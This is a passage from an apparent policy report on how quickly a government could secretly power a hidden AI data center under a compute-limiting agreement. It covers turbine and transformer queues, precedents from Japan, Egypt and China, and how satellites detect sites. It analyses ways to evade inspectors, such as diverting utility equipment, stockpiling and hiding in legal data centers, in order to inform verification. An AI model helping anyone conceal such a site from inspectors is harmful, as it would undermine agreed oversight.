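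Manufacturers also worry about building too much, because for much of the past decade they had more capacity than customers needed. *Natural gas turbine manufacturers see order backlog grow as worldwide demand soars* (Jaffe, 2026) cites an analyst who thinks GE Vernova's expansion to 30 GW depends on firm orders for later years.

A transformer is a simpler machine than a turbine, with two coils of copper wire around a steel core. Alternating current in the first coil magnetizes the core, and the changing magnetism drives a current in the second. If the second coil has ten times as many turns, it delivers ten times the voltage and a tenth of the current. Power companies want a low current because the energy lost in a line rises with the square of the current. Sending 100 MW at 13.8 kilovolts, a common generator voltage, takes about 4,200 amperes. At the 161 kilovolts of the Hawesville lines,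 it takes about 360 amperes, and the same wire loses about 1/136 as much energy.

A transformer's core is made of thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel, whose aligned crystals make it easy to magnetize. According to National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*, only Cleveland-Cliffs makes this steel in the United States. *Mind the gap*, by Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske, reports that the right grade of copper wire for the coils is also in short supply.

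Large transformers are usually custom designs, so skilled workers wind much of the coil by hand. The factory then dries the insulation, fills the tank with oil and tests the unit in a test hall at well above its normal voltage. A plant can't ship transformers faster than it can test them, and a new plant takes years to build. Siemens Energy expects its first American factory for large transformers to start production in early 2027. Hitachi Energy's plant in Virginia should be the country's largest by 2028, according to POWER's *Transformers in 2026*.

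### What the turbine order books contain

GE Vernova's reported gas turbine orders and reservations have roughly doubled in a year. They totaled 62 GW at the end of September 2025 and 83 GW three months later. Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, reports that they reached 100 GW in the first quarter of 2026 and 116 GW in the second. By the end of September 2026 they were 122 GW, according to Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats* (2026).

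Of the 116 GW, 53 GW were firm orders and 63 GW were slot reservations, in which a customer pays to hold a place in the factory's schedule and decides later whether to order a machine. Tom's Hardware mentions a developer who reportedly paid $25 million for one reservation.

The length of the queue depends on whether reservations are counted. At GE Vernova's planned output, the factories would finish the 53 GW of firm orders around the end of 2028 and the full 116 GW around the start of 2031. (This assumes output of 22 GW in 2027 and 27 GW in 2029, years for which the company gave no targets.) A buyer who could take over a reservation might shorten the wait by up to two years. Strazik's account fits the later date. Jaffe reports him saying in the summer that GE Vernova was more than halfway to filling 2031, and in December he was selling slots for 2030, 2031 and 2032.

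Siemens Energy's statements seem to conflict. In April a sales executive said production was sold out and the company was filling orders for 2030 and 2031, according to Womack (2026), in *Data centers drive US gas turbine backlog*. In June an investor relations officer said the company was booked out until fiscal 2028, with slots for 2029 and 2030 filling quickly, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). In August the chief executive, Christian Bruch, put the wait at about three years. Penrod (2026), in *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*, gives the wait as "three years or more."

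The June and August statements are consistent, because a buyer who orders in mid-2026, with the schedule full until 2028, gets a turbine in 2029. The April figure came from a regional vice president who sells large power equipment, speaking in Florida to an American gas industry audience. Siemens Energy has been adding factory capacity for medium-sized turbines, which probably lowers its average wait. Three years is therefore a fair estimate for the company's whole range, and four to five years for a large turbine in the United States.

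Siemens Energy had 69 GW of firm orders at the end of June. It shipped 6 GW in that quarter, and by a rough calculation it would clear the orders in just under three years at that pace. At the 15 to 16 GW that Bruch expected it to deliver in the whole year, clearing them would take about four and a half years.

Mitsubishi Power has the longest stated wait. Javier Cavada, who heads its business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) that the company's order book was full through 2030 and it was signing contracts for delivery in 2031 to 2034. He put lead times at five years or more, up from two years just after the pandemic.

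| Maker | Firm orders | Orders and reservations | Delivery for a new buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 53 GW (June 2026) | 116 GW (June), 122 GW (September) | 2030 to 2032 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW (June 2026) | 90 to 100 GW (expected for September) | About three years, longer for large turbines |
| Mitsubishi | 32 or 35 GW (summer 2026) | Not stated | 2031 to 2034 |

Jaffe gives both figures for Mitsubishi without explaining the difference. At least the larger one covers only large turbines.

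For a hidden project, a turbine's size matters more than its maker. A large turbine can produce several hundred megawatts, which is too much for a 100 MW site and leaves the site without power if the turbine breaks down. Turbines derived from aircraft engines produce roughly 30 to 50 MW each, and a site can install several. GE Vernova took orders for 61 of these smaller turbines in the second quarter of 2026, along with 52 large ones. The smaller turbines also have a queue, and Tom's Hardware puts delivery of many new orders between 2028 and 2030.

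### Transformer waits by type

Most published transformer waits go back to surveys by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie. The usual figures, 128 weeks for a power transformer and 143 or 144 for a generator step-up transformer, are averages for the second quarter of 2025. They appear in *Making the Connection* (2025), by Wood Mackenzie and the trade group American Clean Power, and many later articles repeat them. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) still gave them as the current averages in August 2026, when they were a year old.

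| Equipment | Average wait, first quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2025 | Which sites need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator step-up transformer | 148 weeks | 143 weeks | A power plant that feeds the high-voltage grid |
| Power transformer | 138 weeks | 128 weeks | A site that takes power from the high-voltage grid |
| Switchgear | 47 weeks | 44 weeks | Nearly every site |
| Three-phase pad-mount transformer | 30 weeks | 46 weeks | Nearly every site, close to the servers |
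| Wire and cable | 12 weeks | 14 weeks | Every site |

The averages describe the American market, where tariffs raise import prices and limit the choice of supplier. Waits elsewhere are also long, but probably less uniform. *24+ Month Lead Times* (Fayyaz, 2026) reports that large power transformers took 7 to 14 months before the pandemic and now take well over 24 months in most major markets, with some specialized units taking close to 36 or 48. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* reports that waits in the United States rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 in 2024.

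Nothing suggests that large transformers became easy to buy in 2026. The accounting firm PwC estimates waits of up to four years for high-capacity units (pv magazine, 2026), but that is the top of a range and can't be compared with an average. Boucher and colleagues expect the American shortage of generator step-up transformers to shrink from more than 700 units in 2025 to 140 by 2030.

A hidden site that makes its own power can avoid the two longest waits because it needs no step-up transformer and no substation. Its generators can feed cables at around 13.8 kilovolts, and pad-mount transformers next to the servers reduce that to a few hundred volts, so no current has to pass through the high-voltage grid. The site still needs dozens of these small transformers, as any data center does, and the wait for them grew by 16 weeks in one quarter.

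The fastest possible purchase can also take much less time than the average wait. xAI's new substation in Memphis was in service eleven months after the project became public, at a time when the average wait for a power transformer was more than two years. xAI or the utility must have ordered early, bought someone else's unit or found a quicker supplier.

POWER quotes a broker, Patrick Tarver, who says there is no shortage. He claims he can deliver a standard substation transformer of any voltage class within 12 to 14 months of the buyer approving the drawings, and that utilities wait longer because their rules keep them with a few familiar manufacturers. Tarver earns a commission on each sale, and POWER could not confirm his account. But a cheating government could ignore vendor lists and most technical standards, so his figure may be closer to the wait it would face, even if he is wrong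 about utilities.

### Smaller generators with shorter waits

The fastest new supply comes from used jet engines. The American company ProEnergy turns engines from Boeing 767 airliners into 48 MW generators mounted on trailers. Tom's Hardware reports that these can be running within 30 days of delivery. At xAI's ratio of about 190 MW of turbines to 100 MW of computers, four would supply a 100 MW site.

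The 30 days cover only installation, and a new customer may wait much longer for the trailer. ProEnergy had delivered over 20 trailers, totaling more than a gigawatt, to just two data center clients. A state could try to copy the process with engines from its own retired airliners, but it would have to make new combustors for natural gas, connect each engine to a generator and write control software. Few companies know how to do this.

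Piston engines, which work like large truck or ship engines, come in units of about 2 to 20 MW. Buyers in 2025 typically waited one to two years for the bigger sizes, less than for a large turbine, and the wait has probably grown since. A site with small units needs less spare capacity, because each breakdown takes out only 2 or 3 MW. A site that drew 120 MW could manage with perhaps 55 engines of 2.5 MW, or 138 MW in all, a much lower ratio of capacity to demand than xAI's.

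Diesel engines don't need a gas pipeline, but they burn a lot of fuel. Generating 100 MW takes about 600,000 liters a day, or 20 tanker trucks, and an analyst counting the trucks would soon become suspicious. Diesel is a better choice at 10 MW, which takes only two trucks a day.

Fuel cells turn natural gas into electricity chemically, without burning it. In 2025 the manufacturer Bloom Energy promised to power an Oracle data center within 90 days. It could do this because fuel cells are small, identical modules that a factory can make in advance and ship in any number. They make little noise and have no tall exhaust stacks, so they would suit a hidden site better than turbines would. However, one company dominates this market, and it would know where its modules went.

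Batteries and solar panels have no comparable waiting list, since Chinese factories can make more of both than the world buys. A site could charge its batteries from solar panels, but supplying an average of 100 MW over day and night in a sunny place takes around 500 MW of panels, which cover about 10 square kilometers. A state could claim that the panels served the public grid, and the claim might hold up for years if they were connected to it.

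Rental companies offer the shortest wait when they have spare machines, but in 2026 they had few, partly because of xAI's orders. They also keep ownership of the machines and send their own technicians, so a state would have to trust foreign engineers, who visit every few weeks, to keep its secret.

### Why a government can skip the queue

The waiting time for turbines applies to a buyer who orders today. A government whose power companies ordered turbines three years ago can get one sooner. Suppose a state utility has ten turbines on order, due over the next three years. One arrives every three or four months, and the government can send the next one to a hidden site. The power station that should have received it then opens late, but such delays are common.

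Cavada said that Saudi Arabia was ordering more gas turbines than any country except the United States, and that China was the third main center of demand. A hidden site needs little by comparison. GE Vernova's factories, producing 20 GW a year, make 190 MW of turbines in three and a half days, enough for 100 MW of computers.

A state could divert transformers in the same way, and more of them are idle. Utilities keep spares in case one fails, and a government could take a few, though the grid would then recover more slowly from the next storm. Closed power stations also leave behind the step-up transformers that sent their power to the grid. Transformers work in both directions, so after some adjustments these can draw power from the grid instead. Repair shops can also rewind failed transformers, which avoids the wait for a new core.

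The state could also use turbines without moving them. Many small gas plants run only when demand peaks, for a few hundred hours a year. Dominion Energy's Bushy Park station in South Carolina, pictured in Martucci's article, produces 52 MW. Four plants of that size would supply a 100 MW site at xAI's ratio. If the state built its computers beside them, it would need only fuel and cables. Running the plants around the clock would leave a thermal trace, and the grid would lack them at the next peak, so the state would have to choose plants it could spare.

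The cheapest way around the queue is to buy early. A state that expects an agreement can order generators and transformers while ordinary buyers are doing the same, then store them in a warehouse. Stockpiling is normal in this industry. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* describes how utilities stockpiled pole-top transformers, the small units on street poles, through 2022 and 2023. Those stockpiles later reduced demand on the factories, and the waits for that type began to fall. Data center developers now order power equipment years before they have a customer. A foreign analyst who saw a state utility buying 50 extra pad-mount transformers would have no reason to suspect anything. Once the machines are in the warehouse, C shrinks to the few months needed to prepare the site and connect and test everything.

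### What an agreement would do to the queue

The long waits in 2026 come largely from the AI boom that an agreement would restrain. Siemens Energy expects the world to add 110 to 120 GW of gas turbines a year and estimates demand apart from AI at 70 to 80 GW. Data centers account for most of the remaining 30 to 50 GW. If governments capped AI computing, many of those buyers would cancel their places in the schedule or sell them. Buyers with only reservations would do so first, because they have not yet ordered a machine.

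Investors seem to expect that stricter AI regulation would reduce orders for power equipment. cash.ch's *Hoher Strombedarf* (2026) reports that worries about such regulation in the United States had pulled down Siemens Energy's shares before its annual results in November. Halting a single large project could free a lot of capacity. SoftBank has ordered equipment for just under 8 GW at one site in Ohio, according to Reuters' *GE Vernova prévoit un carnet de commandes dépassant les 250 milliards* (2026). It had already paid more than half the price, although deliveries should pick up only in 2028 and 2029. SoftBank also took a $3.7 billion charge after reviewing its supply plans for data centers, but GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, says the Ohio project is going ahead.

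Some of the queue would remain. Bruch told investors that data centers had taken so much capacity that many other customers had postponed their decisions, and some of them would come back. But a state that wanted turbines a year or two into an agreement would probably find shorter waits, lower prices and a good supply of nearly new trailers from companies that no longer needed them. Negotiators who relied on the 2026 lead times would overestimate the delay, because their own agreement would have shortened it.

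### Which purchases outsiders could see

A few companies make large turbines, and three of them hold most of the orders described above, so outsiders could track turbines from the factory, as with AI chips. A manufacturer knows the buyer, destination and delivery date years before it builds the machine. Global Data Center Hub notes that Chevron ordered seven large turbines from GE Vernova about two years before it signed the contract to sell their power to Microsoft. An agreement that required manufacturers to report such orders would give other parties their first warning when the turbines are ordered.

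Published figures are much less detailed. Manufacturers' quarterly reports give total gigawatts and perhaps the number of units, and manufacturers name only some of their customers. Customs statistics add the exporting and importing countries, usually a month or two after shipment. They put all gas turbines above 5 MW in one category, and they can show an unusual rise in a country's imports but not which building the turbines went to.

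Larger turbine orders stand out more. A 1,000 MW site would need about 1,900 MW of turbines, or 40 trailers of 48 MW each. That is more than half of the aircraft-derived capacity that GE Vernova sold worldwide in the second quarter of 2026, if its 61 units averaged between 30 and 50 MW. A 100 MW site would need four to six units, which would pass as an ordinary purchase by a utility or an oil company.

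| Purchase | Record it leaves abroad |
|---|---|
| New large turbine | Manufacturer's order, three to five years before delivery, then customs data |
| New or rented aircraft-derived turbine | Seller's or rental company's files, then customs data |
| Used airliner engine | Customs data, but as an aircraft engine |
| Piston engine | Customs data, mixed with ordinary backup generators |
| 2.5 MW transformer | Customs data, mixed with ordinary grid equipment |
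| Spare transformer or turbine from the state's own grid | None |

A turbine's intended destination does not prove where it went. In 2016 Siemens delivered four gas turbines to a Russian state-owned company for a power station at Taman, in southern Russia. In July 2017, after journalists reported the move, Siemens acknowledged that the turbines were in Crimea, which EU sanctions barred from receiving them. The diversion took about a year to become public, even though the contract named the site and each turbine weighed far more than a truck can normally carry. Siemens sued for their return and lost in a Russian court, and the two new power stations in Crimea began supplying electricity in the autumn of 2018.

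The Crimean turbines were large and arrived by sea at a port where people could photograph them, but a trailer-mounted generator can travel on ordinary roads. Inspectors would need to check from time to time that each reported generator is at its declared address. A missing generator would be a better warning than any change in sales figures. In a country that makes its own turbines and transformers, as China does, inspectors would have no list to check against unless the government supplied one.

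## Power built under government orders: Japan, Egypt and China

Governments that fear blackouts can add power faster than ordinary customers. They can waive permits, take equipment meant for someone else and pay for several projects at once. Japan did this after its 2011 earthquake, Egypt after a near-total blackout in 2014 and China after shortages in 2021 and 2022. All three built openly, so a secret program would probably match their speed at best.

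### Japan after the 2011 earthquake

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 shut down almost every power station on the Pacific coast of eastern Japan. A presentation by the University of Tokyo's Kaneko Laboratory (2011) lists over 11,000 MW of damaged coal, oil and gas plants, with estimated repair times of three months to two years. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had to replace the lost output before air conditioning raised demand in summer.

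On 15 April 2011, TEPCO announced emergency generators for its stations in Chiba prefecture (*Urgent installation of generation facilities for securing power supply*). It added Kawasaki a week later and Yokosuka on 6 May. TEPCO's table of the finished program, *Emergency installment of new power supply facilities*, has misplaced decimal points in several rows, so the totals below come from multiplying the size of each machine by the number installed.

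| Power station | Machines | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Chiba | 3 gas turbines | 1,002 MW |
| Kashima | 3 gas turbines | 804 MW |
| Yokosuka | 13 gas turbines | 330 MW |
| Hitachinaka | 183 diesel engines, 2 gas turbines | 253 MW |
| Ohi | 2 gas turbines | 209 MW |
| Kawasaki | 1 gas turbine | 128 MW |
| Sodegaura | 102 gas engines | 112 MW |
| Anegasaki | 4 diesel engines | 6 MW |
| Total | | 2,844 MW |

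The table doesn't include start dates. The smaller machines at the six stations other than Chiba and Kashima total about 1,040 MW, and TEPCO probably had most of them running in the first summer. The three large turbines at Kashima were due to start full-time operation in July 2012. TEPCO never had all 2,844 MW at once, because it had retired the Hitachinaka generators by the end of March 2012.

TEPCO bought machines in Japan and abroad. Hyundai Heavy Industries of South Korea supplied the diesel engines at Anegasaki, and Thailand's state utility, EGAT, donated two gas turbines of 128 MW each. According to TEPCO's *Summary of Emergency Power Source Equipment Donation from EGAT*, the turbine at Kawasaki started on 3 August 2011 and the one at Ohi on 11 August. The Kawasaki turbine therefore started 103 days after TEPCO announced its plan for the site. TEPCO credited the gift to a cooperation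 agreement the two utilities signed in 1998.

Those 103 days are the most useful Japanese figure for a hidden project. At xAI's ratio of generating capacity to computer load, a 128 MW turbine could supply about 67 MW of computers, though there would be no backup if it failed. A state with no turbine to spare could get one from an allied country's utility. But TEPCO put its generators inside power stations, which it chose for their space, fuel supply and transmission lines. Installation at a site without a gas pipeline would have taken longer.

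Repairs brought back nearly as much power as the new machines. In May 2011 TEPCO planned to restart three large units at its Hirono and Hitachinaka plants, 2,600 MW in all, by that summer (domain-b, *Tokyo Electric Power Co to restart thermal power plants*, 2011). A state that wanted power quickly would probably look first at its idle plants. It could also free power by asking everyone else to use less, as TEPCO did that summer. A plan from Japan's Cabinet Secretariat (2011) also encouraged companies to install their own generators, so a new generator behind a factory would need no explanation after a real emergency.

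### Egypt's three gas plants

Egypt had far too little generating capacity when most of the country lost power in September 2014. In June 2015 it signed a deal with the German company Siemens for three gas-fired plants of 4,800 MW each, at Beni Suef, Burullus and the site of the new capital (Power Progress, *Siemens ‘Megaproject’ Comes Alive*, 2018). The plants would raise the country's generating capacity by 45 percent.

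Siemens had promised 4,400 MW in the first phase of its project in Egypt. Siemens (2017) reported in January 2017, 18 months after the contract, that 4,800 MW were on the grid and that the company expected to finish in May 2018. The company announced completion on 25 July 2018, about two months later than it had forecast.

Egypt's program took 37 months from the June 2015 deal, although Siemens' *Completion of world’s largest combined cycle power plants in record time* (2018) claims a world record of 14,400 MW in 27.5 months. Counting back 27.5 months from the announcement gives a start in April 2016, ten months after the deal. Siemens may have started counting around March 2016, when financing for two of the three plants closed. But it would then have connected the first 4,800 MW within about nine months, which is implausible unless work had begun earlier. A state planning a breakout should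 count from its own decision, just as the 37 months are counted from the deal.

In these combined-cycle plants, hot exhaust from gas turbines boils water to drive a steam turbine. Each 1,200 MW block has two gas turbines and one steam turbine, each producing about 400 MW. The gas turbines can run before the steam equipment is ready, so they may have supplied most of the first 4,800 MW.

To build faster, a government can leave out the steam side of a gas plant. Siemens had just finished such a plant near Suez, a 650 MW station with four gas turbines, in six months, according to Power Progress' *Siemens Committed To Egypt And Middle East*. This simpler design burns more fuel for the same electricity and sends all its waste heat up the stack, where a thermal camera can detect it.

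According to Siemens, a single 1,200 MW block typically takes about 30 months to build, so Egypt saved little time on each block, even by Siemens's favorable count. It got so much power so soon because crews built twelve blocks in parallel. Building in parallel would do little to help a state that needs one small plant as early as possible. That state would care about the time to first power, and Egypt's best was six months, near Suez.

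Egypt also depended on a foreign supplier for every large machine. The order included 24 of Siemens's biggest gas turbines, a type that now has a years-long waiting list.

### What China added in 2025 and 2026

China added 550 GW of generating capacity in 2025, about 38 times the entire Egyptian program. The 550 GW figure comes from the China Electricity Council, the industry's national association, as reported in Ding, Sun and Yang's *我国新能源新增发电量占全社会新增用电量97.1%* (2026). About 440 GW of it was wind and solar. The government counted over 430 GW of new wind and solar, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026).

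Construction in China slowed in 2026. The country added 250 GW from January to September, 68 percent of it wind and solar (Lin, *前三季度全国电力消费单出炉*, 2026). Solar fell most, from 253 GW of new panels in the first ten months of 2025 to about 124 GW in the same months of 2026 (pv magazine, *Chinese PV Industry Brief*, 2026). The China Electricity Council has cut its forecast for the whole year from more than 400 GW to more than 350 GW (National Business Daily, *中电联：预计2026年全年新增发电装机有望超过3.5亿千瓦*, 2026). Total capacity at the end of October was 4,160 GW, 10.9 percent more than a year before (Xinhua, *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦*).

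These totals greatly overstate the power that China could spare for a hidden data center. They are nameplate capacity, the most that each plant can produce in ideal conditions, and solar panels produce nothing at night. When the council still expected more than 400 GW for 2026, it counted only about 100 GW as effective, meaning that the grid could rely on it when demand is high. This was roughly the expected growth in peak demand (Liao, 2026, *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告*), so nearly all the dependable new power already had a use.

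The same gap appears in China's total capacity, which was 3,990 GW at the end of April, about 150 percent above the expected summer peak of about 1,600 GW, according to Han (2026), *发改委部署全国迎峰度夏能源保供工作*. The government's target for 2030 is a supply margin of just over 10 percent at the moment of highest demand, according to ITHome's *截至 10 月底，我国累计发电装机容量同比增长 10.9%*. Goldman Sachs expects more, about 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030 (Energy Connects' *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US* (2025)). Ten percent of a peak between 1,600 and 1,900 GW would be 160 to 190 GW, so the bank either expects China to exceed its target or counts plants that the planners would not.

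Even the smaller margin is hundreds of times what a hidden site needs. A 300 MW site would use about 0.3 percent of the effective capacity expected in 2026. In 2025 China added about 110 GW of capacity that was neither wind nor solar, an average of about 300 MW a day.

An extra 300 MW would not be noticeable in China's national demand, which varies far more with the weather. In May, planners expected the summer peak to rise by about 90 GW over 2025, but it rose by 50 GW, about 40 GW less than they forecast. Lin attributes slower growth in electricity use that summer partly to cooler weather and a series of typhoons. In Anhui province, households used 16.5 percent less electricity in the third quarter than a year earlier.

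China's coal plants could supply the extra power without any construction. The capacity of China's thermal plants, most of which burn coal, grew 6.3 percent in 2025 to 1,539 GW, while their average running time fell by 312 hours to 3,119 hours (Mysteel's *NEA* (2026)). That is 36 percent of the hours in a year. Thermal output was still slightly lower in the first ten months of 2026 than a year before, according to The Business Times' *China’s fossil fuel power tips towards annual drop on green boom* (2026).

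If an average 1,000 MW coal plant also supplied a hidden 100 MW site around the clock, its annual running time would rise by 876 hours, to about 4,000. That is 28 percent above the 2025 average but only 16 percent above the 2024 average. An inspector with the plant's records might ask about the increase, but an analyst with only the national average could not see it.

### Spare power near the computing hubs

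Since 2022, China has encouraged data centers to move west under a program called East Data, West Computing, which set up eight hubs. The amount of spare power near these hubs varies, and it matters more to a hidden site than the national total.

The north has the most room to divert power. Inner Mongolia, Yunnan, Shanxi, Xinjiang and Sichuan each sent out over 100 TWh more than they took in during 2025, according to Ding and colleagues, an average of at least 11,400 MW per province. Customers elsewhere rely on this power, so it is not strictly spare. But a province that kept 1 percent of its net exports at home would have more than 114 MW, and the other provinces could make up the difference from their own coal plants. Inner Mongolia also planned to add 40 GW of renewables in a single year (Yicai Global's *Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia, Xizang to Meet China's New Energy Demand*). The council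 expected tight summer supply in parts of the southwest, center and east, so the hubs there are worse places to take power from.

Legal data centers would provide cover for a hidden one. Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* counts about 10 GW of projects around the Inner Mongolian city of Ulanqab. In Gui'an, a hub district in Guizhou province, data centers used 3.37 TWh in the first ten months of 2026, an average of about 460 MW (ITHome's *我国前 10 月全社会用电量同比增长 3.7%，全国互联网等数据服务业用电增速超 40%*). This was 41 percent more than a year earlier, so their average load grew by about 135 MW. A hidden 100 MW site would have increased that growth by three quarters, which would stand out if officials reported it honestly. Nationwide, the load of internet data services grew by about 3,500 MW, and 100 MW would be less than 3 percent of that.

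The data center itself may also already exist. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* describes a building frenzy in which even Shaanxi, which is not one of the hubs, built 22 large data centers, and much of China's new computing capacity went underused. A half-empty data center has a grid connection, cooling and a reason to use power. If its owner had never declared it, or had declared it as ordinary storage, a state would need only the chips. But inspectors would presumably check known data centers first, so a disused one on their list would be a poor hiding place.

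Some new sites will not depend on the public grid for all their power. Wang (2026), in *从三个“新”看前三季度全国能源形势*, reports that by September officials had approved 12 projects in which a dedicated line carries wind or solar power directly to a computing site. Carnegie China's *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?* (2026) interprets the policy as a way to use up surplus renewable power. As a side effect, readings from the public grid will reveal less about such sites. They would still need another source at night, because the average large battery installation in China lasts only 2.6 hours at full output, according to the National Energy Administration's *国家能源局举行新闻发布会 介绍前三季度全国能源形势* (2026).

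### Power lines, substations and the companies that make the equipment

China put 47,529 kilometers of new high-voltage lines into service in 2025, or 130 kilometers a day. It did this by building many lines at once, as Egypt did with its power plants. A single very long line still takes about two years to build. Construction of the line from Hami in Xinjiang to Chongqing, which is over 2,000 kilometers long, began in August 2023 and the line entered service in June 2025. By September 2026 China had 25 direct-current lines of this type, able to carry over 340 GW.

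A hidden site would need at most a substation and a short branch line. Siemens and a local partner had energized the first two of Egypt's six new 500-kilovolt substations by December 2016, 18 months after the main deal (Eye of Riyadh's *Milestone for Siemens Egypt megaproject* (2016)). xAI's smaller substation in Memphis took eleven months. A Chinese grid company with transformers in stock could probably build one faster than either, since it builds such substations all the time. A new substation on its own network would also look like routine work.

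Chinese companies make nearly everything a hidden site would need. TBEA, China XD and Baoding Tianwei build transformers up to the highest voltages, and Chinese steelmakers produce the special steel for their cores. Dongfang Electric, Shanghai Electric and Harbin Electric make the steam turbines for coal plants.

Large gas turbines are the main exception. The three companies have mostly built them to designs from Mitsubishi, Ansaldo of Italy and GE, and have depended on these partners for the most heat-resistant parts. Dongfang has also designed its own 50 MW gas turbine, which entered commercial service in 2023 and is a suitable size for a hidden site. The government's 2026–2030 power system plan, *新型电力系统建设“十五五”规划*, still lists breakthroughs in key technology and equipment as a goal for 2030, so planners evidently see gaps.

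Dependence on foreign parts would slow a state that wanted many new large gas turbines. It would matter much less for turbines already in service, because their hottest parts last for years and a training run takes months. It would hardly matter for coal plants, ordinary-sized transformers or piston engines. An agreement that relied on export controls for power equipment would therefore constrain Egypt somewhat but China very little.

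### Megawatts per month

The rates in the table are measured from the order or announcement where one is known. The row for TEPCO's whole program assumes that all of it was in service by July 2012.

| Program | Capacity | Time | MW per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, Thai turbine at Kawasaki | 128 MW | 3.4 months | 38 |
| Japan, TEPCO's whole program | 2,844 MW | 15 months | 190 |
| Egypt, simple gas plant near Suez | 650 MW | 6 months | 108 |
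| Egypt, first phase of the three plants | 4,800 MW | 18 months | 267 |
| Egypt, all three plants | 14,400 MW | 37 months | 389 |
| China in 2025, without wind and solar | 110,000 MW | 12 months | 9,200 |
| China in 2025, everything | 550,000 MW | 12 months | 45,800 |

xAI installed 100 to 180 MW of turbines a month at Southaven, so a single company with rented trailers came close to the pace of Japan's largest utility in a national emergency. Egypt went about twice as fast as TEPCO but had to wait 18 months for its first phase.

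China's rate is far higher mainly because the country is large. Egypt had about 32 GW before its program and added 45 percent in three years. China added about 16 percent in 2025, but most of that was wind and solar. For a hidden project, the size of the system matters more than the speed of building, as it did for Kazakhstan's miners. A 1,000 MW load would have been about 3 percent of Egypt's capacity in 2015.

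Building the power is also only part of the work. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates the time from project approval to running chips for a large data center in ten countries, not including China. The estimates range from 22 months in the United Arab Emirates to 42 in Germany, with the United States at 24. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, got its first 147 MW in 13 months. The main delays the paper describes are permits, queues for grid connections, weak transmission lines and equipment shortages. A government can remove the first two by decree, as easily in secret as in public.

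### What secrecy would take away

Open contracting let Egypt and Japan find suppliers quickly. TEPCO announced its needs within weeks of the earthquake, and offers came from South Korea and Thailand. Egypt could borrow from banks and give the whole job to one experienced company. A state working in secret could not advertise and could approach only suppliers it trusted to keep quiet.

A state building in secret would also lose most foreign contractors. Siemens publicized its progress in Egypt in press releases. It also trained 600 Egyptian engineers and technicians to run the plants, which suggests that Egypt did not have enough trained staff. A country with that shortage could hardly build a large hidden plant alone, but China and several other industrial countries could.

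Siemens had over 20,000 workers on the Egyptian sites, or about 1.4 per megawatt. At that ratio, 190 MW of turbines for a 100 MW data center would take roughly 270 people. The real number would be higher, because small projects need more workers per megawatt and the data center needs its own builders, but a security service could still vet a few hundred people. A 1,000 MW site would take about 2,700 at the same ratio, and keeping that many quiet for a year is much harder.

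If a state trusted only one crew, and that crew needed six months to finish a 100 MW site, ten such sites would take five years, or 17 MW a month. Ten crews would finish them in six months, or 167 MW a month, which is close to TEPCO's rate. Secrecy would therefore delay a large program by years, while vetting and guarding might delay a single small site by only a few weeks.

China might avoid much of even this cost, because the builders would not have to know what they were building. Crews there build power lines, substations and data centers for legal customers every month, and a hidden site could pass as another such project. Only the people who installed and ran the chips would need to know its purpose, and most of them would arrive after the heavy construction.

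## How soon outsiders would notice new capacity

A crew building a hidden site might mistake it for an ordinary project, and so might a foreign analyst who sees it from above. Before other governments can respond, someone has to notice the site, identify it as an AI data center, and convince governments that would prefer to avoid a crisis.

Outsiders can take years to notice a secret site, learn its purpose and confirm it. Syria began building a secret nuclear reactor at al-Kibar around 2001. By 2006 American analysts had noticed an unexplained building in satellite images, but they learned its purpose only in 2007, when they obtained photographs of the inside. Israel bombed the site that September. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor.

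The Syrian reactor never started, so it gave off no heat. A working data center gives off heat and usually has cooling equipment outdoors, so analysts have more to look for, but most of these signs appear late in the project.

### What satellites show during construction

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, through 18 months of images. The last column of the table gives what an analyst could reasonably have concluded from the images alone.

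| Date | Visible in the images | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Two fenced yards and temporary storage units | Somebody is preparing to build |
| October 2024 | Site perimeter and the start of a road | A large site |
| April 2025 | Unfinished foundations | A very large building |
| August 2025 | Steel frame nearly complete | A warehouse, factory or data center |
| November 2025 | Roof well advanced | The same |

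The developer, Khazna, announced the project in October 2024, five months after the yards appeared. It said in late April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, although images from earlier that month showed foundations still missing. Outsiders can therefore use images to check an owner's claims about a known site.

It is harder to tell what an unknown building is for. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment, rows of backup generators, and a substation. Builders usually install these after the roof, so an analyst may watch a site for a year before seeing anything that identifies it.

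Outsiders can usually get images of a site. According to Quartz's *Private satellites spotted a new Chinese military blimp*, the company Planet photographs the world's entire landmass twice a day. Clouds block these photographs, but radar satellites work through clouds and at night. Analysts compare radar images from repeated passes to find changes on the ground, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York.

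Outsiders still have to look at the right place to notice new construction. In 2020, after an explosion at Iran's Natanz nuclear site, researchers at Stanford University's Center for International Security and Cooperation studied the construction of a new hall there. Defense One (2021) reports that they found work began between 30 August and 14 September. Software that analyzed 84 satellite images counted nine times as many vehicles over the next three months. The researchers knew from the start where to look, and they published their findings the following June, about nine months after construction began.

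### Finding a site without a tip

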